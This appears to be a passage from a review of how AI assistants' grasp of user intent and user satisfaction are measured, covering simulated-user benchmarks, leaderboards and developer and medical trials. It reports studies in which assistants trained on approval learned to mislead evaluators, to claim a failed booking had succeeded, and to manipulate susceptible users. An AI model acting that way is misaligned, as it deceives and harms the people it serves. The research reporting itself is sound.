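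The most direct check is to show users the category assigned to their request and ask whether it matches what they wanted. Neither Löwe and Silcock nor Zhang and colleagues could do this, because they used existing text whose writers could no longer be asked. A company could ask a small random sample of its customers while the conversation is still open, and include "none of these" among the answers.

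### Goals that emerge during the conversation

A user who asks for help planning a holiday may not yet know what she wants, so a single labelled message is a poor model of her request. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant can discover preferences the user has not stated. It has 471 travel scenarios, each involving two to four of the following: flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. GPT-4o plays the traveller, at first giving only the basic facts of the trip, then hinting at a preference when the assistant asks a relevant question or after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that her schedule is packed and she likes to spend as little time as possible in transit.

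The assistant has up to 20 turns to ask questions, search a prepared database and choose options. For each part of the trip, the database typically holds one best option, three others that satisfy every preference, ten that violate at least one, and five that are incomplete or irrelevant. The best option earns 1 point, the other acceptable ones earn 0.8, and the rest earn nothing. The final score is the average over the parts of the trip. In the main test, only the assistant's first choice for each part counts. In an easier version, the assistant can offer several options for each part, and only the best one counts.

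Five of the 11 models that Qian and colleagues tested in mid-2025 show the range of results:

| Model | Score with one choice | Preferences revealed | Score with several choices | Preferences revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 27% | 0.710 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 30% | 0.673 | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.307 | 34% | 0.612 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 32% | 0.391 | 17% |
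| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 14% | 0.311 | 15% |

Picking at random from such a database would score about 0.18, so several models gained little or nothing from the conversation. The percentages include preferences that the simulated traveller volunteered when the conversation stalled. No model drew out more than about 31% of the preferences by asking. The figures describe models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced.

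GPT-4o scored highest in the easier version even though it learned less about the traveller than any other model. It could do this because an assistant that lists many hotels will probably include a suitable one without asking any questions. A real traveller would then have to find it in the list.

*UserRL* (2025) makes *UserBench* one of eight training environments, which also cover persuasion, guessing games and tasks that require tools. *InfoPO* (2026) uses the same eight environments, with at most 16 turns each, and adds two further tests. One environment, IntentionGym, is about clarifying vague requests by asking good questions. But the overall score averages all eight, including one where the agent has to infer a hidden rule without any user and one where it succeeds by changing the user's attitude. An agent could improve its average by becoming more persuasive while getting no better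 at finding out what people want.

### Simulated users as stand-ins for people

In all these tests, most of the users are language models. Simulated users cost little and don't get impatient. Their preferences are also recorded, so researchers can check whether the assistant identified them. This check doesn't show whether simulated users behave like real customers.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups asked an assistant for help with travel, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. In every area except gifts, simulated users were more likely to ask for a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work step by step. The groups also differed in how broad their questions were, how they gave feedback, and how readily they noticed that the assistant had made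 something up. They were similar in how useful their conversations were and in whether they explored one topic in depth before moving on.

Some of these differences may have other causes. The simulated users always spoke to a GPT model, while the real users spoke to GPT, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3 and had a wider range of tasks. Still, if real users are more likely to reveal what they want step by step, a test in which simulated users ask for everything at once will underestimate how much an assistant needs to follow up.

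Simulated users may be able to show which of two systems is better even if they behave unnaturally. Bernard and Balog tested two kinds of simulated user against real people's satisfaction with nine film-recommending chatbots. The kind based on a language model was more reliable than an older kind that followed a programmed agenda, but it still had difficulty reproducing people's ranking of the chatbots.

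A more basic limitation is that every preference in *UserBench* exists before the conversation starts, and each hint must point unambiguously to one preference. A real traveller may have no view about hotels until she sees the prices, or may change her mind after reading the options. Tests with simulated users can show whether an assistant finds existing preferences, but not whether it helps people form preferences they will be happy with later.

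### Training an assistant to ask

Standard preference training rewards one reply at a time, which discourages questions. A reply that asks "What tone would you like?" contains no essay, so a judge who sees only that reply will usually prefer a finished draft. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply according to how the conversation is likely to turn out:

Reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − penalty for length + rating for interactivity)

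For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user for the next few turns. The researchers score the resulting conversations and train the assistant to prefer replies that lead to higher-scoring ones.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately writes a program that also makes everything lower-case and deletes common words such as "the", which the user didn't ask for. The trained model first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of helpfulness that looks only at the immediate replies prefers the finished program. The new reward is higher for the question, because the user's answer leads to a program that works as intended.

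Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and tested it with simulated users. The trained model did 18.5% better on the tasks, on average, than the same model prompted to ask questions. For example, it solved 16.5% of mathematics problems instead of 12.5%. Its interactivity rating rose by 46.3%, but that is less impressive because the training had directly rewarded interactivity.

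The researchers then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the version prompted to ask questions, or the trained one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and participants finished 10.4% faster. Users of the trained model also took 15.6% less time than users of the prompted version, which tended to ask unnecessary questions. One user of the original complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". A user of the trained model disliked having to repeat information she had already given.

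The participants were real people who saved time and gave higher ratings, so this is stronger evidence than a simulated score. But they chose from a list of set topics and judged their own documents. No independent reader assessed the writing, and nobody checked whether a personal statement helped its author succeed in an application.

Asking also has a cost, which a simple calculation shows. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, B the benefit to the user if it acts correctly, H the harm if it acts on a wrong guess, and c the trouble of answering a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

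(1 − p) × (B + H) > c

Suppose a correct action has a benefit of B = 1 and asking the user first has a burden of c = 0.2. An assistant that is 90% sure which song to play, where a mistake would do no harm, should play it without asking, because the expected loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is less than 0.2. An assistant that is 95% sure which account should receive a transfer, where a mistake would do harm of 20, should ask, because the expected loss is 0.05 × (1 + 20) = 1.05, which is more than 0.2.

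Wu and colleagues tested when the trained model asks for clarification, using Abg-CoQA, a set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. The model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4o. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the trained model performs better than GPT-4o only when more than about 38% of questions are ambiguous.

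### Whether recognising intent helps users

Few studies have measured both intent recognition and satisfaction among real users, and evidence linking recognition to an independent benefit is even scarcer. The results don't show that better recognition reliably makes users more satisfied.

*User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and Bozkir, 2024) measured how well GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo recognised users' intents and how satisfied users were with the answers. The models identified the intent behind each prompt and rewrote the prompt to reflect it. Even when the model had recognised the intent correctly, users tended to be more satisfied with the answer to their original prompt than with the answer to the rewritten one. The intent label may have left out details that users cared about, or the model may already have understood the original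 prompt. Because the study tested only one way of using a recognised intent, rewriting the prompt, it doesn't establish whether understanding intent is useful.

Zhang and colleagues examined how well models followed instructions, which is related to recognising intent but not the same, and estimated users' satisfaction. Models were more likely to disregard instructions when fixing bugs or reorganising code than when answering questions. Satisfaction was lower for work on improving code than for structured factual queries, and it fell as conversations got longer. Misunderstandings may have annoyed users, but difficult tasks could equally have caused misunderstandings, long conversations and dissatisfaction without any of the three causing the others.

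*UserBench* allows a similar comparison for simulated travellers. Across its 11 models, the correlation between the share of preferences revealed and the quality of the final choice works out at about 0.66 when only the first choice counts, and 0.35 when the assistant can offer several. These correlations may arise because more capable models are better at both asking and choosing. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving the same assistant different amounts of accurate information about what real users want and comparing the results.

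It is reasonable to argue that assistants should stick to the literal request, because guessing at deeper purposes can lead to mistakes and meddling. Bodonhelyi and colleagues' result gives this argument some support, as does the unrequested lower-casing in Wu and colleagues' example. A company can also use its knowledge of a user's goal against her, as in the cancellation chat. But the argument is stronger against assistants that act on their guesses than against those that check them, since the model that edited the user's text without permission was the one that hadn't asked.

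Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 customers who ask a bank's assistant for a higher transfer limit are being scammed, and that the assistant flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest. It will flag 45 victims and about 498 honest customers. Blocking every flagged request would obstruct about 11 honest customers for each victim it protected. Asking every flagged customer whether someone had told them to move the money would take the honest ones only a few seconds. Scammers might have coached some victims to say no, though, so the bank would have to follow up on a sample of transfers to find out whether the question helped.

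## Preference votes, leaderboards and models trained on approval

In a preference vote, a person only has to pick the better of two answers, whereas an intent test requires someone to decide the correct label beforehand. Preference votes therefore suit requests with no single right answer, such as a wedding speech or advice about a difficult boss. Developers use thousands of these votes to rank models and to train them.

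### How votes become ratings

The usual method rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength, r, and predicts how often voters will choose model A over model B:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, produces what Awan and colleagues call Elo-style rankings, after the rating system for chess players. On the Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

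P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

If A is 100 points ahead, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so voters should prefer A in 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%, of comparisons.

Only the gap between two models affects this prediction. If every model on a leaderboard became more flattering, and voters liked each change equally, the ratings would stay the same.

The formula also takes into account how often a model wins, but not by how much. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 comparisons, and each winning answer is worth £1 more to the user than B's. In the other 36, A makes a mistake that costs the user £5. People who relied on A would be £116 worse off in total than people who relied on B (36 × £5 − 64 × £1), although A is rated 100 points higher. With two options, the formula is the same as the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise for treating people's mistakes as random.

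Blind votes have an advantage over satisfaction surveys because the voter doesn't know which company's model wrote which answer. In Awan and colleagues' survey from late 2025, people whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. Part of that gap may be due to habit, which can't affect a vote between two unlabelled answers. But Awan and colleagues point out that the arena's voters judge isolated answers or short exchanges, which are weak evidence of how an assistant performs over months of use.

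### What wins votes besides quality

Voters reward qualities that have little to do with whether an answer is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long-winded. It also cites a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model to score highly on a preference model based on upvotes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The trained model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

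Replacing the voters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. Shi and colleagues note that language models acting as judges also favour long answers, as well as answers they wrote themselves. In Shi and colleagues' comparisons, the judges worked from a checklist of what the user had said she preferred. Even so, human annotators agreed with each other about which answer served her better only 63% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 57% of the time.

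A leaderboard can try to correct for style by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length alone, the adjusted version is:

Log-odds that A beats B = (r_A − r_B) + g × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The analyst estimates g, the effect of length on the log-odds, from all the votes together, by checking whether models win more often when their answers are longer. Suppose A's answers are always 200 words longer than B's and A wins 60% of the votes, which gives it log-odds of 0.41. If an extra 100 words adds 0.15 to the log-odds, length accounts for 0.30 of A's advantage. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. The same method can adjust for headings, bold type and bullet points.

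The correction for length and formatting can take credit away from an answer that is longer because it includes a warning the user needed. It can also miss unjustified confidence, which is harder for software to measure than the number of words or bullet points, so a model that sounds certain when it is wrong would keep most of its advantage.

### Private tests and the Llama 4 variants

Companies can also raise a rating without improving the model they sell. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few providers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and withdraw any scores they didn't want to publish. Meta tested the most, with 27 private variants in the lead-up to Llama 4's release.

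Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be, on average, about 20 points above the models' true strength. A company that submits only one model gets no such advantage on average. If the variants also differ in style, the company testing them learns which style wins votes.

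Access to arena data can also affect a model's scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. In its experiments, even a limited amount of extra arena data improved relative performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. The paper describes this as overfitting, in which models adapt to the arena without improving in general. A more favourable reading is that the models had learned what real users ask for. A gain on ArenaHard alone can't show which reading is right, because the test resembles the training data.

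In 2026, Awan and colleagues still called the arena's rankings a widely cited industry reference. The leading products differed much less in their survey of user satisfaction than in those rankings. Users' ratings of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable, although the sample was small and came largely from technology forums.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the evidence on private testing. It argues that these leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical queries, not how well a model handles long tasks with serious consequences. It offers no new data, and the claim seems too broad. Someone who asks for a shorter version of her own email can tell which version is better, so her vote depends little on persuasion. The criticism applies better to medical or financial questions, where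 the voter may have asked because she didn't know the answer.

### From votes to a trained model

A leaderboard only ranks finished models, but the same kind of vote can change how a model behaves. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a preference model, which gives any answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of strengths, predicts the recorded choices as well as possible.
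3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The third step maximises the average value of:

Score − λ × log(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability of the answer)

λ sets the size of the penalty. If training fully succeeds, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(score ÷ λ), so training can exaggerate a modest preference.

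Suppose 60% of voters prefer a flattering comment on a poem to a blunt one, and the original model writes each equally often. The gap between the two comments' scores is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The trained model flatters 60% of the time with λ at 1, but 98% of the time with λ at 0.1. At the lower setting, the 40% of voters who prefer bluntness almost never get it.

According to *Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 study of Claude conversations, developers now often add synthetic training data generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role. A preference model's mistakes therefore still matter, although the model is no longer the only influence on the finished assistant.

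### Approval that rose without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when training raises approval on tasks with known answers. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to solve programming problems. For the reading task, one reward came from a preference model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another came from a model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

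The researchers then paid 35 people to check the reading answers, giving them three minutes and a reference passage for each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
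|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Training with a reward based on arena votes raised the share of wrong answers to reading questions that evaluators accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote, even when they failed harder ones.

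A later re-analysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. The original code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The preference model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, each model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

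They then repeated the experiment with the arena-based reward, a newer model (Llama 3.1), full stories and an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the preference model's scores rose too. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it did not fall as the scores rose, as it had in the rerun of the original training. The missing text explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the change of model or prompt probably mattered too.

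Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming experiment also cut some of the problems short, though less drastically. Chandna and colleagues still think that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' own feedback. They object to treating Wen and colleagues' figures as an estimate of how often ordinary training leads models to mislead.

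The two studies' results are consistent if the quality of a vote depends on what the judge can check. The model could raise its score by being right when judges had the full story, but only by sounding right when they didn't. Many users are similarly unable to check the answer when they ask an assistant about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease.

### Singling out susceptible users

A model can't learn much about any one annotator, because annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, but users reveal a great deal about themselves as they talk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns from feedback from the users it is talking to. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the conversations that drew the most positive and most negative reactions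 from simulated users.

In one setting, simulated users asked the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. The users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence rewarded the model for encouraging them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

The most worrying experiment used therapy-like conversations with two kinds of user. Susceptible users approved when the assistant supported a harmful wish, and the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

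An average score would hardly reveal this. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 users are susceptible, and that encouraging them turns all their ratings from thumbs-down to thumbs-up. If everyone votes, the share of positive ratings rises by two percentage points, and the company sees a small improvement. Standard tests also revealed little in Williams and colleagues' experiment. After training with users of whom 2% were susceptible, the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no different from before.

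Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed in conventional safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training material. It reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, although it improved the scores on safety tests.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model began trying to talk users out of the trip instead.

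All the users were simulated, and the researchers built in the susceptibility. In the main experiment, the background descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible, although the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint. In another setting, simulated users asked whether to do something harmful and had a good experience after doing it, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The experiment shows that ordinary training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce targeted harm if a small group of users rewards it, but a simulation can't show how many real users would do so.

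### A preference model and disempowering answers

A company might hope that a carefully trained preference model would correct for what users reward in the moment. *Who's in Charge?* tested whether one such model would mark down answers that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic had trained the model, which was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

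To find prompts likely to draw disempowering replies, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, in which a user might ask the assistant to confirm a doubtful belief or tell her what to do. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each one ten times under instructions that encouraged such replies, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations that drew them most often.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and Opus 4.5 classified each answer as disempowering or not. If a user asked for a moral verdict, for example, a direct verdict counted as disempowering, but a reply that referred her back to her own values did not. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model selects the highest-scoring of N answers. The preference model has no effect at N = 1, and its influence is greatest at N = 32.

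The share of disempowering answers among the preference model's top choices hardly changed as N grew. It would have fallen if the model had penalised them. The researchers ran the same test with two artificial judges, one that avoided disempowering answers whenever it could and one that chose them whenever it could. The preference model behaved like neither. It didn't show the strong preference for disempowering answers that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have suggested, but it sometimes chose one when a better answer was available.

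The 360 prompts don't represent ordinary use, because a language model invented them and the researchers kept only the tenth of candidates most likely to produce the problem. The result therefore can't measure how often Claude disempowers anyone. The classifications were also noisy. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, or to identical advice because one version added "but you know best". The researchers warn that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured. Random labelling errors could also have hidden a mild preference in either direction.

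A reply that withholds a verdict isn't always better. Someone who asks whether it was wrong to read her partner's messages may want a straight answer and be able to disagree with it. A preference model that always penalised directness would replace the user's judgement with the developer's.

### Asking after the consequences

Liang and colleagues propose having people rate advice after they learn how it turned out. A person who rates advice as soon as she receives it has to predict the outcome, and the assistant can influence that prediction by exaggerating. Once she knows the outcome, exaggeration no longer helps the assistant. Waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues simulate them, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

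Their main test was an online shop. A customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to choose one of three products or none. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the customer had to ask. Liang and colleagues defined the customer's utility as:

- 0 if she bought nothing;
- −1 if she bought a product that failed her requirement;
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, if her purchase met the requirement.

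Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, made the purchasing decision and supplied the preferences used in training. It compared the conversations as soon as they ended for immediate feedback, or after it was shown whether the purchase met the requirement for hindsight feedback.

Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase can have a utility below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. One trained assistant falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. The model trained with hindsight had lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but higher utility, at 0.18.

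Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant rated the service straight after the conversation. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with hindsight |
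|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these assistants in an A/B test using only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between them. That rating correlated significantly with utility for the assistant trained with hindsight but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. Retraining an assistant can therefore change the validity of a satisfaction question, even if the question stays the same.

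The human study is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in results, because the researchers randomly assigned the participants and calculated utility separately from their ratings. It is weaker evidence about commercial training, because both assistants learned from a language model's preferences. The participants also shopped to meet assigned requirements and chose from a few set questions with prepared replies.

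Simulated hindsight works best when the outcome is easy to know. In the shop, the simulator only had to check a product against a requirement. Liang and colleagues found that even there the simulator needn't be very accurate, since utility was still 0.12 when the small Llama-2-7B model simulated the outcomes itself. Their explanation is that the assistant's claims don't affect the simulated outcome, so the assistant gains nothing by making false ones. But the assistant would still learn to give bad advice from a consistently biased simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicted that borrowers always repay on time, for example, the assistant would learn to recommend loans too freely.

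The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues give a limit on how much a judge can misjudge the difference between two outcomes after seeing N steps into the future:

Maximum error = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, ten steps can leave out up to 31% of the largest possible difference, while 50 steps leave out less than 0.5%.

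Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when effects occur in several stages. If a simulation of the video customer's discount stopped after three months, it would include £18 in charges but none of the £12 payments that followed. A longer simulation would also have to predict whether she would start watching again, and the cancellation chat contains very little evidence about that.

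## Experiments that compare users' ratings with their results

For some tasks, researchers can measure the consequences of an assistant's help within hours instead of simulating them. For example, they can run a program's tests, or ask doctors which illnesses fit a set of symptoms. If users also say how much the assistant helped, researchers can compare their answers with the measured results.

### Programming assistants that people liked

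In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without help. The rest had one of seven language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they ran later, after that model's release. They used hidden tests to check whether each program was correct.

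People without assistance took 400 seconds per task on average. The table combines the autocomplete and chat versions of each model, except for GPT-4o, which people used only in chat.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no assistance | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | Autocomplete suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 4.2 | 9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 3.3 | 5% |
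| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 5.1 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds faster | 6.9 | (chat only) |

The larger CodeLlama model saved people time and the smaller one didn't, yet people rated the larger one lower and accepted fewer of its suggestions. Some of their reasons were sound. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, and 54% of those who commented on its autocomplete version complained that it ignored the context of their code. Still, in chat, people completed tasks 22.8% faster with the larger model than with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%).

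The data from Mozannar and colleagues are too weak to support their conclusion that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. The mismatch comes mainly from one pair of models, and the difference between their acceptance rates could easily be chance (p = 0.19). GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate and also saved the most time. The study shows that a preferred assistant isn't always the more useful one, but only about 25 to 35 people used each version, too few to estimate how often preference and usefulness differ.

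Only GPT-3.5 saved people a statistically significant amount of time, and no model significantly raised the number of tasks they completed. People rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with either.

The researchers also checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, and this measure did better. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than those from the smaller one, which matches the time savings. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so keeping a suggestion is better evidence that it was useful than accepting it.

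### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with experienced professionals on their own work. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was:

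Change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The researchers estimated the change in completion time with a regression that adjusted for task difficulty. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The measured change was a 19% increase, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119, while the developers thought it had taken about 80. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%.

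The developers misjudged the difference AI made, though they weren't bad at judging time in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't. AI's effect is much harder to judge, because nobody does the same task both with and without the assistant. The time the developers saved on typing and searching was obvious to them, but the time they spent writing prompts, waiting and checking output may have been less so.

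The developers could often see when the output was poor, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, but they still misjudged how much time the errors took. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. A developer who cares more about effort than speed could be right to like a tool that makes the work take longer, and measuring only time would miss that benefit.

The setting matters too. Becker and colleagues found signs that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of those projects contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects. They cite a 56% speed-up from an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which programmers had to build a simple web server as fast as they could. But they point out that this task was basic and probably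 resembled much of the model's training data.

### The 2026 follow-up

The slowdown should not be read as a description of current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
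|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal. The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. The missing tasks and people were those that developers expected AI to help most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimates. It also believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

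The refusals are some evidence that the tools now work, since people were turning down money to keep them, but they are not proof. The developers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time, and would presumably have had similar reasons to keep it. The 2025 trial still shows that competent people misjudged an assistant's effect on their own familiar work by about 40 percentage points. Nobody has measured how large that gap is with the tools of 2026.

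Self-reported gains have grown since then. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the *value* they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. These estimates can both be true, because a researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week even if the dashboard hardly matters to her project. A survey that measures only speed would count all the time saved as a gain.

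METR had no experiment to check the survey against, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

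### Medical knowledge that didn't reach the user

Medical advice from an assistant is harder for users to test than code, which they can at least run. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report an Oxford-led trial of 1,298 adults in the UK, with data collected from August to October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

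Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for every scenario. Four other doctors had independently listed the relevant conditions, and a participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one of them.

The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, which makes it possible to follow the information through the exchange:

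| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model produced a useful suggestion. Much of this loss came from participants leaving out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those they added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other received advice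 to lie down in a dark room.

The score fell by at least another 34 points between the model's suggestions and the participant's answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Their choices were therefore only slightly better than random picks from the model's list. When asked to justify a choice, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

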